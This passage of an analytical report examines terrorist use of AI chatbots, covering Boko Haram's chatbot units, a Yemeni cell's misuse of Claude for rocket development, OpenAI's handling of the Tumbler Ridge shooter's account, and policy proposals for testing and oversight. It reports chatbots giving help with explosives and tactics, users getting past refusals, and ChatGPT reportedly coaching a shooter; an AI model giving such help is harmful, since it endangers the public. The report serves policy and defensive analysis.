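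The claim about the November 2025 Red Fort explosion in Delhi is more serious because the bomb killed people. According to the subheading of McElroy's story, Tech Against Terrorism found that the cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making. The photo caption makes the stronger claim that the attack "received AI assistance". The cell's use of ChatGPT doesn't establish that it helped them, because it could have refused or given a vague or wrong answer.

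The cell clearly learned how to make a working bomb, but it could have learned from manuals, contacts or its own experiments, with ChatGPT adding little or nothing. Even the cell's conversations with ChatGPT would settle this only if there were also evidence that the bomb-makers had followed its answers.

Even less is known about the teenager whom Canadian police arrested in Montreal in late August 2026. They suspected him of planning a school attack motivated by extremist ideology. *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an October review from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, quotes the police as saying that he "is alleged to have used artificial intelligence in the potential planning". Both the use of AI and the planning are unproven. Most of the details remain secret, and the suspected attack never took place.

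In two other cases from 2025, people also used AI with little apparent effect. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* describes the arrest in Vienna in April 2025 of an 18-year-old inspired by the Islamic State. The authorities suspected him of planning to attack an embassy and a mosque. Investigators found no imminent plot, but they did find ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives. Public reporting has not explained whether he got past ChatGPT's guardrails. ChatGPT may have helped the investigators, who could read his intentions in the logs, more than it helped him.

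In New York that June, police arrested a man for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks. Wells reports that the man claimed to have "used AI" to help make it. That is more help than the logs show in the Vienna case. But he may be boasting or trying to spread the blame, so his claim needs to be checked against his conversations with AI.

### Boko Haram's AI units

An armed group can spend years learning to use a tool and can pay for training that a lone teenager could not get. On 10 July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published a field study of how Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria, uses AI. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. They came from both main factions, the one aligned with the Islamic State and its rival. According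 to ADF Magazine, they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists.

The former members named six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They described using them before, during and after operations to identify captured equipment, fix weapons, improve explosive devices, adjust tactics and work out what had gone wrong. Earlier research had mostly found jihadists using AI for propaganda, which outsiders can see online, whereas nobody outside the group could have seen a commander ask a chatbot why his last attack failed.

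Foreign operatives, some linked to the Islamic State, taught selected members how to use the tools. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes dozens of members gathered round a big screen while trainers they called "the white guys" coached them. HSToday reports that the sessions took place in the Islamic State's faction between 2023 and 2025, and that 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one of them. The rival faction got its own training through other jihadist contacts.

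Both factions then set up specialist units. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that each had five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves, so they gave their questions to a commander or a unit member, who asked a chatbot and passed on the answers. The units also managed the accounts and paid subscriptions.

An arrangement like this could make a group less dependent on a few experts. Broekaert and Clarke write that the Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. A unit with chatbot accounts might replace some of what such people knew, but it would be less able to replace the practical skill they gained from building and testing things. Broekaert and Clarke cite several terrorism scholars who consider this skill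 essential to successful innovation.

### How much did the group gain?

The former members believed AI had helped them a good deal, and described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. One recalled that the group had once sent 200 fighters on an operation and lost 60, and said AI had helped it see that 20 fighters would sometimes be enough.

Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or claim that AI made possible any attack that could not have happened otherwise. ASIS International quotes a stronger passage from her report, about several improvements combining to allow complex operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". That passage compares the combined effect of the improvements with the effect of each alone. It doesn't establish that Boko Haram could not have made the same improvements another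 way.

The main difficulty is that the chatbots came with other help. The foreign trainers brought laptops, gave lessons and stayed in touch afterwards, and they belonged to a network that has long passed on weapons skills and battlefield tactics. A group that receives trainers and chatbots at once may improve because of the trainers. A commander who has lost 60 of 200 men might also decide to send fewer next time without anyone's advice. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to compare units that had both training and chatbots with units that had only training.

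The advice did not always work. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film, and that 18 fighters died practising it while eight succeeded. That is probably more deaths than the group suffered in some of its attacks. The plan may have been bad, or the riders may have lacked a skill that no written answer could give them. However, one former fighter told Juelich that AI gave accuracy and that "trial and error can kill you", according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

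The interviews may not be fully reliable. Former members may exaggerate to interest a researcher, or find it easier to talk about a chatbot's advice than about their own choices. Access to the chatbots was so restricted that some of them may have known only secondhand what role the chatbots played, and an order passed down as "the AI's advice" could have been partly the commander's own idea.

But the central claim, that Boko Haram made organised use of chatbots, is hard to explain away. Members of rival factions, trained through different contacts, gave similar accounts. They also described embarrassing failures, which people who only wanted to impress would probably have left out. And the factions put money and some of their better-educated people into the units, apparently for a considerable time, so the leaders must have thought the units were worthwhile. This is good evidence that the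 factions found chatbots useful, but much weaker evidence of how much the chatbots helped them.

The movement was also very dangerous before it had any of these tools. ASIS International puts the conflict's death toll at about 43,000 since Boko Haram emerged in the early 2000s, and chatbots were not available for most of that time.

### How old the evidence is, and what the companies replied

Most of the use that Juelich documents dates from 2024. Accounts differ on when she conducted her interviews. The Washington Examiner dates them to 2025 and 2026, whereas Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them mostly to 2023 and 2024, which may be when the events took place. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, but Chow reports use as late as mid-2025. Some interviewees may have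 left later, or heard about the later use from people who stayed.

In response, AI companies told *The New York Times* that their safety measures had improved significantly since then, according to ASIS International. This is plausible, since they have released several generations of models in that time, and Juelich did not test whether the group's methods would work against the latest safeguards.

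ASIS International calls the companies' claim debatable and offers three pieces of evidence. The weakest is a study by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, which found that the major companies' safety commitments had mostly eroded since 2025. A company can weaken its public promises while its chatbot gets better at refusing harmful requests, so the study reveals little about the safeguards Boko Haram encountered. The other two, *Killer Apps* and the July pilot, used newer models than most of those Juelich's interviewees described and found that the models still gave a lot of help. GAO's covert test in spring 2026 had a similar result.

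None of those tests compared a 2024 model with a 2026 model on the same requests, so they can't show whether the safeguards improved. The companies may be right that they did, but the tests show that any improvement was not enough, and a trained group might still be able to use the chatbots.

The former members said the chatbots declined sensitive requests, but they saw this as a nuisance that trained users could manage. In the passage that ADF Magazine quotes, the users circumvented "some safeguards", and nobody has counted the requests on which they gave up. ICCT therefore goes too far when it concludes from the study that terrorist groups can easily bypass "all guardrails". But the July pilot, which used single questions, would have badly underestimated what users could get if they had coaching, several accounts and colleagues to ask.

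### A failed rocket test in Yemen

A chatbot's provider can read what its customers typed, so it doesn't have to rely on their memory as interviewers do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. AFP's *Anthropic Says Yemen Fighters Used Claude AI To Build Guided Rockets, Missiles* (2026) describes one case, in which Anthropic identified a "cell of threat actors" in northern Yemen running three weapons programmes.

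*Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI* (El Deeb, 2026) reports that the users tested a guided rocket, but the test failed. Anthropic knows this because the users later asked Claude why it had failed. The company said they did not succeed in "fielding an operational device". It blocked their accounts after identifying them.

A provider can learn of such misuse from its records, but it may learn of it late. Anthropic had evidently not blocked these users before they worked on a weapon, tested it and returned with questions. A block at that stage could still stop them from using Claude to correct the fault, but they could have asked another company's model.

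The failed test doesn't prove whether Claude was useful to them. Claude might have saved them time, and a program that reaches its first failed test in one month instead of six has gained five months. Engineers also learn from failed tests. But the users might have reached the same point with textbooks, or their design might have failed because they trusted a wrong answer from Claude. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. By that measure, a project that produced no working weapon had caused little or no harm by the time Anthropic reported it, though it might have led to harm later.

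The users' identity is also uncertain, and Anthropic did not name them. Iran-backed Houthi rebels control northern Yemen, which suggests that they were the users, but Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told the Associated Press that it was "unreasonable and illogical" to think they would rely on open sources for military technology. He has an obvious interest in saying so. But the Houthis already have missiles and drones, and a group with its own arsenal and territory is much closer to an army than to the lone attackers in most of the other cases.

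Anthropic's report included six cases of conventional weapons development, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, not because they were typical, so they can't show how common such attempts are. They also leave out anyone the company failed to notice.

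### Do the later cases answer the sceptics?

In September 2025 Wells concluded that AI did not appear to have given attackers in any of the public cases a capability or technique that would have been hard to get without it. He found no significant shift in what attackers could do, and described terrorists' use of AI as "largely ad hoc and experimental".

Wells compared terrorists with organised criminals, who had taken up AI much faster. Criminals were using it for convincing fraud, fake identities and computer intrusion, and he thought the harm was obvious. If high costs or effective countermeasures had been holding terrorists back, they should have held criminals back too. He thought it more likely that terrorists had gained little from AI so far, and that many found their existing methods good enough. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. AI is well suited to fraud, which consists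 largely of words and pictures, whereas an attacker has to act in the physical world.

Broekaert and Clarke also think people overstate how readily terrorists innovate. They object to the common picture of violent groups seizing each new technology while the authorities never catch up. They say adoption usually begins with flawed experiments, and groups use the technology effectively only after a period of trial and improvement.

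Broekaert and Clarke treat the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan as a good example of the early stage. In June 2025 its magazine declared AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim, then withdrew the declaration as a mistake after other jihadists reportedly mocked it. The magazine's advice on AI was shallow. For example, it suggested asking a chatbot for ideas for a business selling modest clothing. On the Islamic State's chat server, Broekaert and Clarke found supporters discussing explosives and cyberattacks, but they found more talk about what AI might do than proof that anyone had used it that way.

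Several of the cases came to light after Wells wrote his article. He described terrorists' use of AI as ad hoc, but that is not true of all groups, because Boko Haram had trainers, subscriptions and dedicated staff. Former members say much of this was already in place in 2024, a year before the article. Wells described the public evidence fairly, but it did not yet include Boko Haram's use, which was among the most organised.

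His conclusion about capability has held up better. The public evidence on Delhi and Montreal doesn't show that AI gave the suspects anything they could not have found elsewhere. The users in Yemen did not get a working guided rocket, which might have been a real advance for them. Boko Haram is the most likely exception, since its former members describe stronger bombs and better tactics. But the group already used bombs and tactics of these kinds, and the improvements could have come from its foreign trainers. Juelich calls the group's use of AI conventional, though some of her interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons.

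Small Wars Journal reports that Broekaert and a co-author, Webber, found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025. This fits with Broekaert's scepticism, because more plotters can use AI while each of them gains only a little. She and Clarke expect AI to make the likelier kinds of terrorist activity only moderately more severe, though they add that small gains can build up.

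They also warn against being reassured by the small number of known plots. Police often don't disclose the plots they foil, and researchers seldom see the full investigation even when an attack succeeds. Boko Haram's case supports this warning, since its AI units became publicly known only after a researcher travelled to northeast Nigeria. The lack of a public case in which AI was decisive is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than it would be if investigators routinely published their findings.

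### Weighing the record

The ICCT review gives the most useful count for Europe and North America, because it covers a defined region and period and excludes the many people who use AI only for propaganda. Its three researchers identified at least 11 terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the start of 2025, or about one every two months. They analysed 12 violent plots in all. Tech Against Terrorism's total of more than 30 is compatible with this count because its tracker also covers mass violence without a terrorist motive.

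ICCT describes AI as "quickly becoming a key feature in terrorist activities". Whether 11 plots support that depends on how many plots the authorities on the two continents uncovered in that time. Eleven would be more than a fifth of 50 plots, but less than 3% of 400. The true number of AI-assisted plots is probably higher than 11, because investigators don't always search for chatbot use or announce it. As with the tracker, the use of AI in a plot doesn't necessarily mean that AI made the plot more dangerous.

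There is strong evidence that attackers have used AI, but weaker evidence that it helped them. Police have chat logs from Las Vegas and Vienna, Anthropic had the conversations from Yemen, and members of two rival factions independently described chatbots as part of Boko Haram's work. But the editors who considered the Las Vegas logs judged ChatGPT's role secondary, and the rocket in Yemen failed. The evidence is weakest for the biggest claims, that AI led to bigger explosions and better attacks, which rest on what former fighters remember.

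A single well-documented case could change this. It would need to show that a plotter was stuck on a problem, that a chatbot's answer solved it when his other sources had not, and that the attack depended on the solution. The users in Yemen went back to Claude with a problem they were stuck on, but the public record doesn't show all three for any of the attacks described here.

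## What are developers and governments doing about it?

Anthropic could block the weapon-builders in Yemen because they were using its service, where it could read their conversations and close their accounts. A benchmark that grades one answer at a time doesn't measure that kind of defence.

### Layers of defence

The provider of a closed model can use training and filters to shape each answer. It can also monitor how an account is used over days or months, ban it, and in the most serious cases alert the police.

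| Layer | What it responds to | Does a single-question test measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | The request and the conversation so far | Yes, for one request |
| Filters | The text going in and coming out | Yes, if the testers use the same service as the public |
| Account monitoring and bans | A user's behaviour over time | No |
| Referral to police | Signs that a user may hurt someone | No |

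*Our commitment to community safety* describes how OpenAI's slower layers work for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag an account, and people then read the material in context, because software can detect a worrying phrase without identifying what the user meant. The reviewers may dismiss the case, send it for closer review or find that the user broke the rules. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, but users can appeal.

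Two chatbots with the same refusal rate may therefore protect the public very differently, because one company might notice a customer who has asked about weapons every night for a month while another never looks. The benchmark that Digital Public Square is developing with the Christchurch Call Foundation will get closer to real use by grading a chatbot's replies across whole conversations, but it won't grade what the company does about the account.

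With an open-weight model, only the training comes with the download, and the person running it can leave out the filters.

Each layer also involves trade-offs, which outside experts convened by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the industry's counter-terrorism body, described in its *Artificial Intelligence Working Group Report* (2025). A company that gives its customers more privacy can monitor them less, and one that makes its model refuse fewer requests may give determined attackers more help. Small companies often lack the staff to moderate well. The experts concluded that such measures "can rarely prevent determined misuse". GAO's investigators later got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tested.

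### The account that OpenAI closed

*OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account without telling the police. Eight months later, on 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the victims were students at the local secondary school.

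O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter on 26 February that an automated system had detected the account and staff had then reviewed it. According to the letter, the staff decided that the user had broken the company's rules but did not alert the police because they had not found "credible and imminent planning".

About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a commentary by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI.

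Much of the difficulty comes from the requirement that a threat be imminent. The requirement makes sense for an emergency call, because the police have to decide quickly whether to break down a door. But an attack eight months away isn't imminent, so a company that applies the rule correctly will not report someone early, when the police and the person's family would have the most time to intervene. Relaxing the rule means reporting people who may have no plan and may never form one.

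The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary acknowledged that the company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public. A ban without a referral can be easy for a determined user to get around, and the company may then lose track of someone it had already identified as worrying.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. As Owen (2026) reported in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, the province asserts that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the shooting. That is possible, but officers would also have had to take the conversations seriously, find lawful grounds to act and do something whose effect lasted for eight months. The case for referral doesn't need certainty on any of these points,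 since the police could at least have combined the warning with whatever else they knew about the shooter, while OpenAI had only the conversations.

### How many false alarms?

A chatbot company has to find a few dangerous people among hundreds of millions of users. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack. An automated system that catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users would flag about 50,000 harmless people. About one in 1,000 flagged users would be planning an attack.

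Human reviewers can greatly improve these odds. If they cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 80% of the real cases, the company would refer about 540 people to the police, of whom 40 were planning an attack. If they used a looser standard that cleared only 95% of the false alarms but kept 95% of the real cases, the company would refer about seven more people who were planning an attack and 2,000 more who were not.

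These figures are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse, but the trade-off would remain because attackers are so rare. Whether the looser standard is worth it depends on what happens after a referral. A quiet check against police records does little harm to an innocent person, but armed officers at the door could do him a great deal. According to Edelson, OpenAI has similarly said that frequent referrals could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. Some of the false alarms would also involve people who are suicidal or in distress, who may need help from someone other than the police.

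Reporting is simpler when the material itself is illegal. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records that the company sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. For those reports, staff and software had to recognise illegal material, whereas a referral about violence requires them to predict what someone will do from words that a novelist or an angry teenager might also type.

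If a company fails to refer a user to the police, they can't easily make up for it by requesting his data, because officers won't ask about someone they have never heard of. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025) also restricts such requests, to protect customers from speculative ones. The company gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

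### What has changed since the shooting

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria after consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. Reviewers can now refer a user if they see a potential risk of imminent violence, even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She said the company would report the Tumbler Ridge account if it found it today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact point for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on its automated systems' thresholds.

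The new criteria are a real change, but it is easy to say they would have caught this account now that its owner is notorious. A stricter test would be to have reviewers apply them to all the accounts that OpenAI banned for violent content in June 2025, without knowing which was hers, and count how many they referred.

Outsiders have had trouble examining the original decision. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and details of the shooter's ChatGPT interactions. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026), the company did not comply, and the commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered it to produce the information in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order. The commissioner is also investigating whether the chatbot's responses could have influenced behaviour. Encouraging an attacker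 would be a different failing from staying silent, because it makes an attack more likely rather than missing a chance to prevent one.

Reports in September that ChatGPT had coached the shooter increased the pressure for new laws. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. The law professor Robert Diab replied in The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) that existing offences would be adequate once Parliament passed Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The bill would give AI companies legal duties that victims could cite in court, without amending the Criminal Code.

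Bill C-34 would require regulated chatbot services to lower the risk of harmful content. If a user expressed an intention to hurt others, the service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a human support service. A new Digital Safety Commission would also issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. A public body would then set the threshold instead of each company, and could explain and revise its decision openly.

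Critics expect the bill to produce too many reports. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions* warns that companies facing unclear duties and large fines will monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the proposed administrative penalties at up to 10 million dollars or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. A company with billions in revenue would risk far more by missing an attacker than by reporting a harmless customer, so the worry is reasonable. Clear guidelines would reduce this risk of over-reporting, especially if they also specified what companies should not report.

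Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement the department tabled in October, acknowledges that the bill touches constitutional rights, including freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search. The bill excludes private messaging to protect privacy, but it covers chatbots, to which some people confide things they would not tell a friend.

The bill is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the minister will largely decide which amendments succeed.

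### Extremism in developers' safety documents

*Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026), a GNET review from August 2026, found that the OpenAI and Anthropic system cards it examined mentioned extremism without defining it, and that Google's did not mention it. The review also covered the developers' risk frameworks, which matter more because they commit a developer to stronger safeguards, or to holding a model back, when a test shows serious danger. System cards only report what the developer tested.

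OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework do not treat terrorism and violent extremism as a separate risk, although OpenAI's names terrorists as people who might seek chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. So a model could give extensive help with planning a shooting without triggering any of the commitments that a dangerous answer about a pathogen would trigger.

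All three companies prohibit terrorist use in their usage policies. Those policies give them grounds to close an account, but don't show how often their models would help a terrorist. Developers publish new cards with new models, so later cards may contain more information than those Heath read. Heath has an interest in the subject, since he tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic and runs a company that advises on such testing. But the frameworks are public, so anyone can check what he found in them.

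Heath's review also qualifies Tech Against Terrorism's claim that its benchmark is the first of its kind. Researchers at West Point analysed 2,250 extremism-related requests on five platforms in 2024, and a benchmark called XGuard used 3,840 test prompts in 2025. Both found that safeguards failed at meaningful rates. Heath distinguishes them from the July benchmark because they were one-off academic exercises. A regular test is more useful for holding developers to account because it can show whether a new model is better or worse than the last.

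### What GIFCT can share

Nearly all the leading AI developers or their parent companies belong to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Its AI working group ranked the ways terrorists might exploit AI by likelihood and impact. The group treated the use of AI to look up information about weapons and tactics as a priority, and judged that using it to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack was less likely but would do more damage. It based the ranking on expert judgement and known cases, not on measurements of how often each kind of misuse occurs.

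GIFCT's main technical tool, which predates chatbots, is a system for sharing digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. When one member company identifies a file, the others can find copies. This works for a propaganda video that thousands of people repost, but it does very little about chatbots, because a chatbot writes a new answer for each user and sends it to nobody else.

Heath proposes instead that GIFCT's members share patterns of misuse and that governments contribute what they know. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, has also published an argument that governments should share threat intelligence with AI developers. Each company sees only its own customers, so a group that moves between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as Boko Haram's units did, may look unremarkable to all three. Sharing the patterns would help, and would intrude much less than sharing the names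 of customers who have committed no crime, but it would do nothing about models run on private laptops.

### What governments test for

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 gave federal agencies until 1 August to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release. The order also calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities and decide which are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Separately, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, has agreements with major developers to test models before release. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) says these agreements cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

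He complains that officials merely assume terrorism falls within one of those categories, and that nobody appears to plan a systematic test of how models respond to a would-be terrorist. He has a point, because someone planning to drive a van into a crowd doesn't need a pathogen or a computer exploit. Bombs are a partial exception, since developers' work on CBRNE weapons includes explosives. In the July pilot, models were likewise much stricter about explosives than about planning and security. That doesn't prove that official priorities caused the difference, but developers have the strongest reasons to improve what governments and their own frameworks measure.

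British and European oversight has similar gaps. Heath notes that the UK's AISI lists criminal misuse as a subject for its tests but doesn't specifically mention terrorism. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act lists CBRNE weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks, but not terrorism. The EU's AI Office is the strongest regulator in his survey because it can demand access to models and impose large fines, but terrorism is not one of the specific risks its enforcement covers.

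EU law gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after the authorities alert them, and the UK's Online Safety Act also requires platforms to take it down. These rules suit material that people post publicly. But when a chatbot gives a user instructions in a private conversation, nobody else sees them to report them, and the user has already read them by the time anyone removes them.

The US government can act quickly against a closed model. In June 2026 it temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hadley points out that such controls work only on closed models, because each runs in one place under one operator. Heath found no public case of a government using export controls to keep an AI model from terrorists.

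A more modest proposal, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, is before Congress. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to report to Congress on the threat every year for six years, but would place no duties on developers. Regular reports could still help, because intelligence agencies see investigations that researchers don't.

Senator Hassan called for more action when GAO's report came out in November, warning that unless Congress acted, a major AI-assisted attack was "a question of when—not if". Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* that she next planned at least one hearing on AI safety for early 2027. She did not announce a bill with the report, and GAO made no recommendations. A hearing could at least get the four companies to explain publicly what they had changed since the tests.

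### Would Tech Against Terrorism's proposals work?

Hadley wants every developer to test for terrorist misuse as a separate category. He would score a model's willingness to help separately from the uplift it provides, because a model that agrees to help but answers badly needs a different remedy from one that answers well. The tests would cost little. His organisation paid for the July pilot itself, and a large developer could afford to repeat it for every model, though it would need specialists to judge the answers. If developers added terrorism to their risk frameworks, a poor score could delay a release. Otherwise, they could publish the score and change nothing. The tests would also need harmless questions, to catch models that refuse too much.

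He also wants outside specialists to build the benchmarks and publish the results, under standards that governments agree on within months. Publication would let customers compare models and let other researchers criticise the methods. For the same reason, Tech Against Terrorism should explain who graded the answers in its own tests. Publishing the questions would be a mistake, because developers could train their models to pass the test and attackers could study the questions. A public ranking might also point attackers to the weakest model, but they can already find a compliant one by trying several, and a low score would hurt a company with a reputation to protect more than it would help them.

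For open-weight models, Hadley proposes that developers try to remove their own guardrails before release and report whether they succeeded. He knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published such a test. He thinks a competent team could find out whether a frontier model's guardrails can be removed within a few weeks, which is much less work than training one. But he also thinks the guardrails on every open-weight model can probably be removed, so most developers would already know roughly what to expect.

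The main drawbacks would come from acting on the result. If a model is highly capable and its guardrails can be removed, Hadley favours a controlled release or none. That could deprive hospitals, researchers and smaller countries of useful models, and it would achieve little if a developer elsewhere published a similar one a month later. The rule would work best if the main countries that produce open-weight models adopted it together. Even without such an agreement, it would give developers a reason to fund research into building models that lose their abilities when their refusals are removed, which Hadley regards as one of the most valuable unsolved problems in AI safety.

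His last proposal concerns the companies between a published model and its users, including websites that host the files and inference providers, which run open-weight models on their own computers for paying customers. He wants inference providers to make proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale, much as a bank asks a new business where its money comes from. Legitimate researchers would have to identify themselves too. Hugging Face has already warned that some of Tech Against Terrorism's recommendations could undermine open research.

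These checks would mostly affect the largest and most capable models that have had their safeguards removed, which few people can run without renting hardware. They would not affect a small model on a home computer. Their benefit would depend on how many countries adopted them.

### Should catastrophic weapons come first?

Hadley thinks funders and officials have their priorities wrong. He accepts that work on catastrophic risks is legitimate, but says speculative scenarios take money and attention from harms that are "already killing people". Terrorists' usual choice of weapons partly supports him. CSIS notes that a failed experiment with a new weapon wastes a group's time and money and embarrasses it, so most groups have good reason to keep using guns and ordinary bombs.

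The argument for putting catastrophic weapons first is that they could do far more harm. Suppose that AI's help with conventional attacks causes 20 extra deaths a year, and that its help with biological weapons creates a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. AI's help with biological weapons would then cause an average of 100 deaths a year, five times as many, even though in most years it would cause none. If the chance were one in 100,000, the average would be ten, and AI's help with conventional attacks would cause more deaths. Nobody knows the true probability well enough to settle the question with this calculation, and a small probability alone is no reason to ignore a risk.

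Guardrails may also do more good against catastrophic weapons than against simple attacks such as stabbings, which take hardly any knowledge. Building a catastrophic weapon takes rare knowledge, so withholding it could stop an attacker. A developer that wants to prevent the most deaths for each legitimate question it refuses therefore has good reason to be strictest about pathogens.

Hadley's argument is weaker where he treats several dangers as one. Much of his criticism is about scenarios where an AI system escapes human control, but the government's biological and chemical tests deal with people misusing AI, which is his own subject. His pilot's most serious findings included accurate answers about CBRNE weapons.

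*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. A pre-mortem assumes that a disaster has happened and works backwards to its causes. The study ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong, which makes it easier to check than most warnings about AI. Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, is a co-author.

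The two priorities compete less than Hadley suggests. A developer that already tests its models for biological risk could add a terrorism benchmark for little extra money, though it would have to divide its human reviewers' time between the two. The checks he wants on open-weight models and their hosts would help with both, because someone seeking a pathogen and someone planning a bombing could download the same model, with its safeguards removed, from the same website.
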